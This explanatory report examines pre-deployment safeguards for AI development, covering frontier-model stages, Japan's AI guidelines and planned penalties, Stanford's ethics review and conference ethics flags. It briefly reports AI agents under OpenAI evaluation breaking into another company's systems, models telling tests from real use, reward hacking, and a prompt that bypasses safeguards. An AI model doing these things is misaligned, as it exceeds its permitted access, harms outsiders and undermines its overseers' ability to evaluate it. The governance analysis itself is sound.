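# Safeguards in AI research and development: transparency, safety, ethics, accountability and social acceptability before deployment

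## The research and development stage and the five aims of its safeguards

The research and development stage of an AI system covers everything its developer does before people outside the organisation can use it: planning, funding, data collection, training, testing and use inside the company. Deployment means making a system available for real use. A safeguard is a rule, procedure or technical measure meant to prevent, limit or reveal harm.

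Safeguards for the research and development stage vary. Japan has published voluntary principles for developers, China made ethics review compulsory in 2026, California requires some disclosure by law, and the large AI companies write many of their own testing rules. Five aims recur across these safeguards: transparency, safety, ethics, accountability and social acceptability. These aims are hardest to meet for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because few people outside the developer can see them before release.

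### From proposal to release

Suppose a large American company sets out to build a frontier model called Heron. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of such a model into stages, though these overlap in practice.

Heron begins as a proposal. Researchers ask for chips, staff and money, and executives decide whether to commit them. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but rejecting the proposal at this point wastes very little. The board or the investors can also reject it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, argues that investors are unlikely to do so because their valuations more often reflect speed than risk. In a university, the funder could intervene at this stage, for example by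 making an ethics review a condition of the grant.

Developers and data workers next collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, then clean and filter them. Someone has to decide what to do about private information, copyrighted books and passages that would help a person make a weapon. A manager or a company lawyer can halt the collection. The people who wrote the text have difficulty objecting because developers disclose little about their training data, and do so inconsistently.

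Training turns the data into a model. Software runs example after example through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to reduce its errors. The first and largest round, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. They can use a checkpoint to test the unfinished model, restart after a fault or return to an earlier version, so each one is also a convenient point to stop training. The company's technical leaders decide whether to stop. If the company rents its chips, the supplier could in principle cut off its access, though it would need to know of a reason to do so.

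Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training process rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. These rewards and penalties may depend on people's preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether code works. Developers decide what to reward, and they can easily choose a poor proxy for what they want.

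They also want Heron to work as an AI agent, a model that can use tools, such as a web browser and a computer interface, to pursue a goal over many steps with little human help. Practicing this requires the unfinished model to take actions, so the safeguards must now cover what Heron does on computers as well as what it writes.

An evaluation is a systematic test of a model's abilities, weaknesses or likely effects. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. Many also have a safety framework, a written policy linking levels of model capability to required safeguards; twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. If tests show that Heron can help a novice make a biological weapon, the framework may require stronger safeguards before work continues. But the company wrote the framework and interprets the test results. The *International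 AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that tests before deployment do not reliably predict how a system will perform or what risks it will pose in real use, and that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

Outside evaluators may take part in the testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that at most laboratories these evaluators can ask questions, give warnings and publish their findings, but have no power to halt anything.

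The company now begins using Heron internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment, meaning that the system performs real tasks, but only for the organisation that made it. Employees may use a version that refuses no request. They may also let it read private code, change experimental programs and launch training runs, none of which a public chatbot could do. Internal use can be extensive. By January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had put the AI-generated share of the company's internal code at roughly 90%. Managers decide which staff may use Heron and with what permissions, and outsiders may never hear of it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers have become more open about external releases, but that outsiders know far less about how they decide on internal ones.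 Some researchers suspect that many companies have no real procedure for these decisions.

The last step is release. Engineers connect Heron to a chat interface, content filters and other software, and the company decides who can use the model. The company might give access to a few trusted customers, offer the model to everyone through a service it hosts, or let anyone download the weights. It cannot reverse a decision to allow downloads, because nobody can recall the copies.

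On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). The order asks companies to submit frontier models for government review 30 days before release, though they may decline, as The Next Web reported in *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create a licensing requirement for AI models.

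Public debate tends to focus on release, but Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. By then, someone has chosen which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, and those choices may have made the release inevitable. In Heron's case, people inside the company or financing it held nearly every power to stop the work.

In the American and European AI rules of 2025 that Kwon and Casper studied, most obligations begin when a developer releases a system to outsiders. They contrast this with other dangerous industries, noting that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols before testing starts.

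### Five aims, and how they conflict

A project can meet one of the five aims and fail another, so it helps to keep the definitions apart.

- Transparency means giving others the information they need to judge a system or its developer. For Heron this might include a system card, the developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards.
- Safety concerns harm, whether it comes from an accident, from criminals misusing the system or from behaviour its developers never intended.
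- Ethics concerns whether the work is right: whose data it uses, who carries the risk, whether anyone should build the thing at all. A reliable system can still fail here. Software that picks out members of a persecuted minority does more harm the better it works.
- Accountability exists where a named party must explain its decisions to someone who can impose consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish it from answerability, which is the explaining alone. If a record of who decided what can change nothing, they write, "the name is decoration".
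- Social acceptability is a matter of whether a technology deserves acceptance, given the reasons for it and the fairness of the process. Social acceptance is only the fact that people go along with it. Millions of users are evidence of acceptance. They do not settle whether the people whose work or data the system affects had a fair hearing.

These aims can conflict, most obviously transparency and safety. Suppose Heron's testers find a prompt that gets past its safeguards and produces advice on making a weapon. If the company publishes the prompt, other researchers can check both the finding and the fix, but attackers can also immediately try it on rival models. If the company withholds it, outsiders have to take its word that the safeguard now works.

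*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines this trade-off for models in internal use, weighing the benefits and risks of disclosing information about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Its framework covers both public documents, such as system cards, and private reports to regulators. That division seems about right for the weapon example. The regulator gets the exact wording, and the public learns that a flaw existed and when the company fixed it, though the public then has to trust the regulator.

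The US government faced a similar conflict with its own review scheme. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Some of the secrecy may be justified, since a detailed test for dangerous abilities is also a guide to them. But it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the test is any good, or even to say who is subject to it.

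### The Collingridge dilemma

Whatever its aim, a safeguard also has to come at the right time. In *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge (1980) called this difficulty the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are clear, the economy has come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies to AI Collingridge's observation that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

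Even careful study would leave some of this ignorance in place, because a young technology keeps changing. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that its effects become evident only as people turn it into products, use them widely and build them into social and economic life. Laboratory tests of Heron could not fully show what happens when whole professions come to depend on it.

An episode in June 2026 illustrates how disruptive late control can be. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. The company concluded that it could comply only by shutting them down for everyone, and they were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the failure was the lack of a trusted, standard US process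 for evaluating such a security concern and of a proportionate remedy to apply, but does not claim that the concern was baseless.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues for acting early on technologies that spread quickly and whose failures set off further failures, because intervening on limited information could prevent harm that a later, better-informed intervention might not. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. A government that waits for proof before legislating therefore adds that wait to the time lawmaking takes.

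On the other hand, a rule that officials write without enough knowledge may miss the real danger and then be hard to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as half of an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting can leave society exposed. Delaying development also harms people if it holds back useful work in medicine or science. *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* argues that failing to innovate is irresponsible too.

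Collingridge's remedy for the dilemma was to make mistakes easy to correct, and he put little faith in better prediction. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many scholars cite the dilemma but neglect this part of his work. Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open, preferring those with low fixed costs, and choosing technologies where people can discover and repair an error quickly. He was wary of projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and a dependence on specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

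Frontier AI has several of those features. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many extending for years. Commitments that large can make a course of development hard to abandon before the public has used the models it produces. Competition also makes it harder to change course. Collingridge thought rivals tend to perfect the same design instead of exploring alternatives, and AI companies openly say that none of them can slow the field alone.

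If Collingridge was right, choosing a safeguard involves more than deciding whether to act early or late, because some early measures leave room to change course. These include a pause at a checkpoint, a trial with a few hundred users and a rule that lapses unless lawmakers renew it. Someone still has to judge when a change is due, and Collingridge offers less guidance on that. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted affected people to have a say in decisions but never explained how to identify them in advance or give them real influence.

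The dilemma also assumes that a technology shows its effects after people adopt it, which is no longer a safe assumption for frontier AI. Developers already use unreleased models in their own work, including to develop the models that will replace them. Testing has also harmed outsiders. In the most notable case, which became public in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems.

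## Voluntary principles for developers: Japan, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, a Japanese government panel drafted principles for AI developers as soft law, meaning official guidance without legal penalties. The panel exempted work in secure laboratories, partly because it expected such work to have little effect on society. As of December 2026, Japan still relies on soft law for AI development, although the government is drafting a bill with penalties.

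### Nine principles in three groups

Japan hosted the G7's information and communications ministers in April 2016. The ministers discussed a one-page document from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, which listed eight principles for developers. They agreed to continue the discussion, and the ministry set up an advisory panel of academics and company executives, including people from NEC, Fujitsu, Google and Microsoft Japan. In July 2017 the panel, the Conference toward AI Network Society, published its *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions*.

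The panel added a ninth principle, collaboration, and softened several of the others. The ministry had proposed "ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". In the panel's version, developers "should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems". The panel made the same change to the principle on the ability to explain and verify a system's behaviour.

The panel sorted the nine principles by purpose:

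- Promoting benefits: collaboration. Developers should help their systems connect and work with other people's, for example by following international standards.
- Reducing risk: transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy and ethics.
- Winning acceptance by users: user assistance and accountability.

The transparency principle covers systems that might affect someone's life, body, freedom, privacy or property. Under it, developers should consider whether people can verify a system's inputs and outputs and explain its judgments, as far as the technology reasonably allows. The panel specified in a footnote that it was not asking anyone to disclose algorithms, source code or training data. A developer could therefore satisfy the principle without telling people anything about how it had used their data.

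The panel's advice on controllability remains the most relevant. It encouraged developers to look in advance for reward hacking, in which a system formally achieves its assigned goal but misses what the developer intended. The panel took the term from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others. It also advised developers to check whether supervision would work in practice, including whether a person or another trustworthy AI system could notice a problem and then shut the system down, repair it or disconnect it from the network.

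The panel's safety principle mainly concerned machines. The panel said developers should prevent systems from harming people and property "through actuators or other devices". Actuators are the motors and similar parts that let a system move things. The panel suggested reducing the energy of moving parts and adding controls such as automatic brakes. It also said that if a robot might have to choose whom to protect in an accident, its designers should explain the intended choice and the reasons for it. The principle does not clearly cover a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon, because the person does the harm.

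Under the ethics principle, developers should respect human dignity and individual autonomy, and take particular care with systems linked to the brain or body. They should also try to prevent unfair discrimination caused by prejudice in the training data. The panel gave no procedure for deciding whether a project should go ahead.

Accountability meant giving users helpful information, explaining a system's technical characteristics and listening to a range of people. Rosenbacke and colleagues would call this answerability rather than accountability, since it carries no consequences. The panel aimed to improve social acceptance of AI, not to test whether AI was socially acceptable.

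### The closed laboratory

The draft guidelines applied to development "at a stage of connection to networks", but not in closed spaces, such as laboratories or sandboxes (isolated test environments), that were sufficiently secure. The panel's reasons for this limit were respect for academic freedom and the size of the impact on society. Yet in its comments on controllability, it recommended experiments in such spaces as a way to assess risk before practical use.

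The two positions are compatible as long as the system stays isolated. A researcher who wants to know whether a system will hack its reward has to give it the chance, and the system can't harm outsiders if it can't reach them. But the exemption then depends on the security being sufficient, and the panel named nobody except the developer to judge that. A developer whose isolation had a flaw would think itself exempt until something got out.

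This reasoning looks weak for frontier models in 2026. OpenAI's incident in July showed that tests can harm outsiders, and a company's internal use of an unreleased model can affect the public even without an escape. The appeal to academic freedom holds up better, at least for a university group studying a small model, but it is much less convincing for a company developing a commercial product. The panel based its exemption on where the work took place. If it had used capability instead, most university work would have stayed exempt, but the guidelines would have covered the testing of frontier models.

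Read literally, however, the rule would cover much current development. Companies train agents to use web browsers and other online tools, and an unfinished model with an internet connection is not in a closed space. All nine principles would apply to it, but the developer could ignore them without penalty.

### The AI Act and the guideline of December 2025

The government later merged the 2017 draft with two other sets of guidance into *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The guidelines first appeared in April 2024 and reached version 1.2 in March 2026.

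Parliament gave this approach a legal basis in May 2025 with the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, usually called the AI Act. The law mainly promotes AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, one of the law's aims is to make Japan the friendliest country for developing and using AI. But its basic principles also call for transparency in research and development, because wrongful or careless work could lead to crime, leaks of personal information or copyright infringement. Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines. Under Article 16, it collects information, analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and gives developers guidance and advice.

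Businesses "must cooperate" with government measures, but the Act contains no penalties. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, the government may publish the name of a company that violates its obligations under the Act.

On December 19, 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the other ministers, issued the guideline required by Article 13. The *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* has ten elements: human-centricity, fairness, safety, transparency, accountability, security, privacy, fair competition, AI literacy and innovation. Half of these share a name with a 2017 principle. Controllability no longer has its own heading. Parts of it survive in a line reserving the final decision on the scope of AI use for a human and in advice to prevent unintended operation,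 but the guideline omits the 2017 questions about monitoring, shutdown and disconnection.

The Headquarters also adopted a life-cycle approach, in which an organisation manages risk at every stage from research to use in society. This removes the general exemption for closed laboratories, but research institutes take on the more specific duties only when they provide the AI they develop to third parties. Universities get further latitude because the Act obliges the government to respect researchers' independence when it makes policy involving universities, a point the guideline repeats in a footnote.

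The Headquarters did not set a single standard of appropriateness. It reasoned that the risks of AI change as the technology advances and that society's tolerance of them may change too, so each organisation should keep risk at a level its stakeholders accept. There is some sense in this, since people may come to trust a system that worries them now, and one bad accident could reverse that. But stakeholders' acceptance of a risk doesn't show that the system is safe or ethical.

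The government has also left little time for objections to its AI policy. It revised its wider AI Basic Plan in June 2026. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained in its comments on the draft, *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026), that it had less than a week to respond. It said the consultation on the December guideline had followed a similar process. Since August, a separate working group has been reviewing the list of risks in the ministries' business guidelines. The news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun) reported in *AIリスク見直しのWG* (2026) that the secretariat's papers for all of the group's three meetings remained unpublished.

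### One robot under both texts

Suppose a university laboratory builds a robot that lifts care-home residents out of bed. A learned model controls how it grips and moves. The laboratory trains and tests the robot for a year, tries it in a care home, then hands it to a company that will sell it.

| Stage | Draft guidelines of 2017 | Guideline of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and tests in a closed laboratory | Exempt, though the panel recommended such tests | The ten general elements apply, with respect for the researchers' autonomy |
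| Trial in a care home, with the robot online | All nine principles apply. The laboratory should limit the force of the motors, add automatic braking and check that staff can stop the robot | The general elements apply. The specific duties begin here if the trial counts as providing the robot to a third party |
| A resident's family asks what data trained the robot | The panel did not ask developers to disclose it | The laboratory should answer as far as possible. If the data is a trade secret, it should still consider and discuss the request sincerely |
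| Handover to the company | The laboratory should explain the robot's technical features and share information | The laboratory should manage risk across the life cycle, assess possible misuse and explain the robot's limits and prohibited uses |
| The robot injures someone | The draft provides no penalty | The government can study the case and give advice, but the AI Act provides no penalty |

Existing laws on injury and personal data would apply throughout. The 2025 text gives the family a better claim to information and makes the laboratory think about risk sooner. The older text is more useful to an engineer working on the robot itself, because it gives concrete advice about brakes, shutdown and the force of moving parts.

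### The case for soft law

The two ministries say they prefer guidance to binding rules because legislation is too slow to keep up with AI, and because detailed obligations might discourage innovation. Japan wants that innovation partly because its population is ageing and its workforce is shrinking. The 2017 panel had also thought regulation inappropriate while the technology was still developing.

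Soft law can also reach more people. The panel explained that its guidance could cover all developers because it was voluntary. A law with penalties would probably have needed exemptions for small firms and hobbyists. Officials can also correct guidance quickly. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the government drafted a revision of the AI Basic Plan about six months after adopting it, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks in mind.

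Companies can ignore this guidance, so the government appeals to their commercial interests. The ministries warn that a business may lose opportunities if society finds its efforts inadequate, and the Headquarters expects companies that explain their safeguards to gain in value. This could work reasonably well for a product on sale, but it works less well before release, when customers can't see what the developer is doing and so can't reward or punish it.

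The clearest measure of uptake is the number of organisations reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched under Japan's presidency in May 2023. The process produced an international code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to report voluntarily on how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their responses. The Strategic Headquarters counted 24 reporting organisations in December 2025. By March 2026, according to the ministries, there were 25, including nine Japanese companies.

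That is one more organisation in about three months. By comparison, 60 countries and regions had joined a group of governments supporting the process by December 2025. A short list could still be valuable if it included the few companies that build frontier models, and published answers give outsiders something to compare. But the number of reports is not evidence that any developer delayed a training run, changed a test or gave up a project because of the code. The 2017 draft had no reporting scheme, so there is even less evidence of its effects.

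### The case against, and the planned penalties

Japan's government has supplied some of the best evidence against relying on soft law alone. On November 18, 2026, a Cabinet Office working group issued an outline for revising the AI Act. The group noted that some businesses had not cooperated with government investigations under Article 16, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026). It named neither the businesses nor the investigations, so it's hard to say how serious the refusals were. But if companies can decline even to answer questions, officials may not learn of a danger in time to advise anyone about it.

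Developers that spend time and money on voluntary safeguards may also be at an unfair disadvantage to those that don't. SB Intuitions, a Japanese AI developer, gave the working group a similar warning, saying that rules which missed foreign providers would put the burden on domestic companies that took precautions. Anthropic's Japanese arm told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient". It supported binding duties for frontier developers, such as reporting serious incidents and producing a risk report every six months, and suggested that a Hiroshima report should count towards them. Google urged the government to avoid rigid rules and any duty that applies before a company offers its AI to users.

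As a compromise, the working group proposed requiring providers of high-performance AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information, make recommendations and issue orders. A company would face punishment for refusing to report or disobeying an order, but not simply for having poor safeguards. The group also wanted a larger role for Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates the safety of models.

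On November 27 the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill along these lines. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the government wants to finalise the bill early and then submit it to parliament. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the proposed maximum penalties at a fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders and a year in prison for individuals. A fine of that size would matter to a start-up, but a company building frontier models could pay it easily, so the prison term and the power to inspect premises may matter more.

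It is less clear whether the law would cover research and development. The working group called it inappropriate to regulate AI development as such, and it applied the duties to companies whose AI services have a certain level of use in Japan. Under this proposal, a developer testing an unreleased model would fall outside the binding rules, unless the duties attached to its existing products also covered its next one. The final bill may go further. *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese report by IT之家 (ITHome) based on Japan's Kyodo News, describes duties on companies that develop and operate high-performance AI, and includes loss of control among the threats.

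## Ethics review before funding: the Stanford programme

Developers faced no penalty for ignoring Japan's 2017 principles. A research funder has more leverage because it can withhold money until an applicant has addressed the harm a project might do. Since 2020, Stanford University has required researchers who want a grant from its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) to first complete the Ethics and Society Review, in which a panel of professors questions them about how their work could affect society.

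### What human-subjects review leaves out

American universities already had ethics committees called institutional review boards, which must approve plans for research on people before scientists can begin collecting data. These boards grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and exist to protect the individuals whom scientists study.

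Much AI research never reaches institutional review boards. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that Stanford's board treats a project about an algorithm as research on software, even if courts might later use the algorithm to decide who gets bail. When a project does reach a board, its members "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" under the Common Rule, the federal regulations that govern the boards. Boards generally take this to mean that they should not consider risks to society, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*.

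In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, David Magnus, a bioethicist who helped found the programme, gave the example of a team developing wearable robots. The team had thought carefully about the risks to its volunteers but had not considered the privacy problems likely once people wore the robots outside the laboratory.

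The limit exists because almost any study could contribute to some harm eventually, and a board that tried to trace every consequence might never approve anything. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, has recommended a modest extension in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*. Boards would also minimise risks to living people whom the research endangers but who aren't its subjects. That would cover a pedestrian near a test of a self-driving car, but probably not a defendant who stays in jail years later because of software based on a study's published results.

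### From a one-page statement to the money

The researchers begin by submitting a statement of about one page with their grant proposal. The template in Stanford's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* has three parts for each risk: a description, a principle that anyone in the field should follow to reduce it, and a design decision that puts the principle into practice. Suppose a new sensing algorithm could help employers spy on their staff. The principle might be that the people being sensed should stay in control, and the design decision might be to keep all the data on the user's own device. The programme's founders began asking for concrete decisions after early applicants named risks but only argued that they were unlikely.

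HAI next judges the proposals on scientific merit and forwards only those it would like to fund. At least two panellists read each proposal, one who knows the broad field and one who brings a different perspective, so a philosopher might read a medical proposal. The first panel drew on nine departments, including anthropology, computer science, history and medicine. Each panellist writes comments and scores their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers receive the comments without the panellists' names. They never see the scores, which the chairs use to decide which proposals need a meeting.

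After the meeting, the panel recommends some proposals for funding straight away and asks the other teams to respond. This exchange, by email or in conversation, takes one to two weeks. The researchers add their replies and any new commitments to the statement. The panel then sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money. The panel can advise against funding as a last resort. If it can't agree with the researchers, HAI's leaders decide.

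Bernstein and colleagues describe how this worked for a proposal to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and which students the training data would represent. It also warned that software rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those who were easiest to retain and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The researchers agreed to design the tutors on the assumption that a teacher was in the room, to test them with diverse groups and to consult experts on educational equity. The promise to consult experts leaves almost everything open, but the assumption about the teacher restricts the product itself.

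The panel was more lenient with a team developing a way to sense stress at work. In its statement, the team recognised that oppressive employers and repressive governments might use the technology, but offered little beyond taking privacy seriously. The panel sent the statement back. The researchers replied with a plan for protecting their data, but it didn't address what would happen after someone commercialised the research. They then promised to explain the privacy features of their design, and why these mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, though it seems a weak safeguard because an employer that wants to monitor its staff can ignore what the papers say.

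### The first-year evaluation

Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the programme after it had reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. The panel sent back all six of the large proposals and ten of the small ones (29%), including three that it returned more than once. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several.

On 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned. The table shows how many of the 35 involved each main type of risk. The panel's column counts only risks that weren't in the researchers' statements, which partly explains its lower numbers.

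| Type of risk | Raised by researchers | Added by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Data, participants or users that don't represent the population | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for the human-subjects board, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Too few of the affected people involved in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse, such as mass surveillance | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society generally, such as job losses | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

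Researchers were good at spotting gaps in their data but less likely to ask which groups would suffer if the project succeeded, and the panel contributed most on that question. Researchers and the panel also spent time on matters that were the responsibility of the older boards.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects responded to the survey. All of them were willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those whose proposals had passed immediately would do so only if HAI required it. Some 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, but Stanford gives a wide 95% confidence interval for that figure, from 37% to 77%.

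In interviews, the researchers described more modest effects. Of 16 interviewees, four could name something concrete they had changed. One engineering team reconsidered its whole approach and made privacy its leading research question, with healthier buildings as an application. Six others were at too early a stage to name a change but expected the review to affect their work. Five reported no change. The remaining interviewee said the panel's concerns were about data collection, which the team had already finished.

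There are other reasons for caution. The programme's founders wrote the evaluation, though they brought in outside researchers for the interviews. They had no record of participants' earlier views on ethics, and a few participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. People may also be reluctant to criticise a process that controls their funding. Most importantly, Bernstein and colleagues measured opinions about the projects' design and didn't follow the projects to see whether they did less harm. Although 73% of respondents thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely, a project can avoid criticism and still hurt people.

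### The programme since 2021

The programme has grown steadily, and by November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, covering $67 million of research funds. Bias came up in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Stanford HAI (2024) gave these figures to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine. The panel has also received requests to review projects outside the grant process, according to The Stanford Daily.

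Probably the best evidence for the review is a case that Stanford HAI described to the NSF. Some researchers wanted to build an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. Before they had built anything, they worked through the examples in the template for their one-page statement and realised that someone could use the algorithm to find poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel encouraged them to do more. They consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. When they returned for advice, the panel began developing a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

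The 2021 evaluation remains the main evidence on how often teams changed their plans, because the newer figures count only proposals and risks.

The review continues. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, the call for grants that HAI planned to award in November 2026, required the usual one-page statement and listed the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria, alongside novelty and intellectual merit. In the first-year interviews, an engineer had already worried that applications would receive a combined score for science and "societal good". HAI gives no weights, so it's hard to tell how much the recommendations matter.

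Other organisations have shown interest in the Stanford review, but there is little evidence that any have copied it in full. *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation* (2023), from Stanford's Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub, reported that several major technology companies were using the review as a model and that the European Commission's ethics service was among the bodies learning about it. The hub didn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check what they adopted. According to a Rockefeller Foundation summary, participants at a Stanford-led meeting on spreading such reviews felt that institutions build solutions for their own circumstances and rarely try to apply the lessons elsewhere.

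The NSF could bring a similar process to far more researchers. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directs it to include ethical, social, safety and security considerations in its assessment of grant proposals. Applicants currently describe the "broader impacts" of their work. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, point out that funders' criteria tend to emphasise public benefit, which gives applicants little incentive to mention harm. Stanford HAI proposed asking about potential harm in the part of the application that covers broader impacts. The NSF collected comments until December 13, 2024, through its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343*, since archived.

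### Review at publication

Conferences have tried to intervene at the end of a project, when researchers submit their papers. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to include a statement about the broader impact of their work, which it later replaced with a checklist. Prunkl and colleagues thought such requirements could make ethical reflection a normal part of research. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) report that earlier studies found that discussion of harms and limitations varied, and that people had difficulty turning ethical principles into practice.

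NeurIPS also gained some power to reject papers on ethical grounds. In 2021 it rejected one and accepted several others subject to ethical conditions. However, Bernstein and colleagues object that conferences enforce their requirements only at the end of a project, after researchers have chosen their data, models and evaluation methods.

Nishi and colleagues tested how much difference late review makes. They used another leading conference, ICLR, because it publishes all of its submissions and reviews. ICLR reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review, and the number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Nishi and colleagues searched for later versions of the flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn, and read each pair to confirm that it was the same project. This left 446 resubmissions.

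In 217 of the papers, the authors had changed nothing related to the ethical concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of harms. Only 76 papers (17%) had different methods or procedures. Some of those authors had removed information that identified people, and others had added safety tests or restricted access to their data.

Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection. One author told Nishi and colleagues that peer review was "really about an editorial process". Only three of the 25 authors they invited agreed to an interview, so such remarks illustrate the pattern but don't show how common the attitude is.

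The 17% figure may understate how effective ethics flags are, because the sample leaves out authors who fixed a problem and had their paper accepted at the first attempt, as well as any who abandoned a project because of a flag. Reviewers can also be wrong, and in most of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern. Still, an author who disagrees with a reviewer can often submit to another conference. Nishi and colleagues therefore want authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit. They also suggest a short ethics submission before the full paper, while authors can still change how they collect data.

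The 17% and Stanford's 58% are not directly comparable, because the first counts changes to research and the second is the share of people who reported some influence. A closer match to the 17% is the four of 16 Stanford interviewees who named a concrete change, and on that measure the advantage of early review looks smaller. A stronger argument for early review is that a team can easily change the data it plans to collect, whereas replacing a finished dataset may mean repeating the whole study.

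### Ethics by design in EU-funded research

The European Union has also examined the ethics of research before paying for it. Under Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, applicants completed a checklist of ethical issues. Proposals in line for funding then went through an ethics review, usually after the scientific evaluation, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. At the European Research Council, staff first decided whether proposals that raised no immediate issues needed full screening. Two or more independent experts carried out the screening, and serious or complex cases received a deeper assessment.

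SHERPA, a Horizon 2020 project, developed a method called "ethics by design" that continues after a grant is awarded. Developers attach ethical requirements to each phase of building a system. In *Guidelines for the Ethical Development of AI and Big Data Systems*, Brey, Lundgren and colleagues set out seven requirements adapted from those of an EU expert group: human agency, safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, wellbeing and accountability. They apply these to the six phases of a widely used model of data projects (business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment). The guidelines come from a research project and are not a Commission rule.

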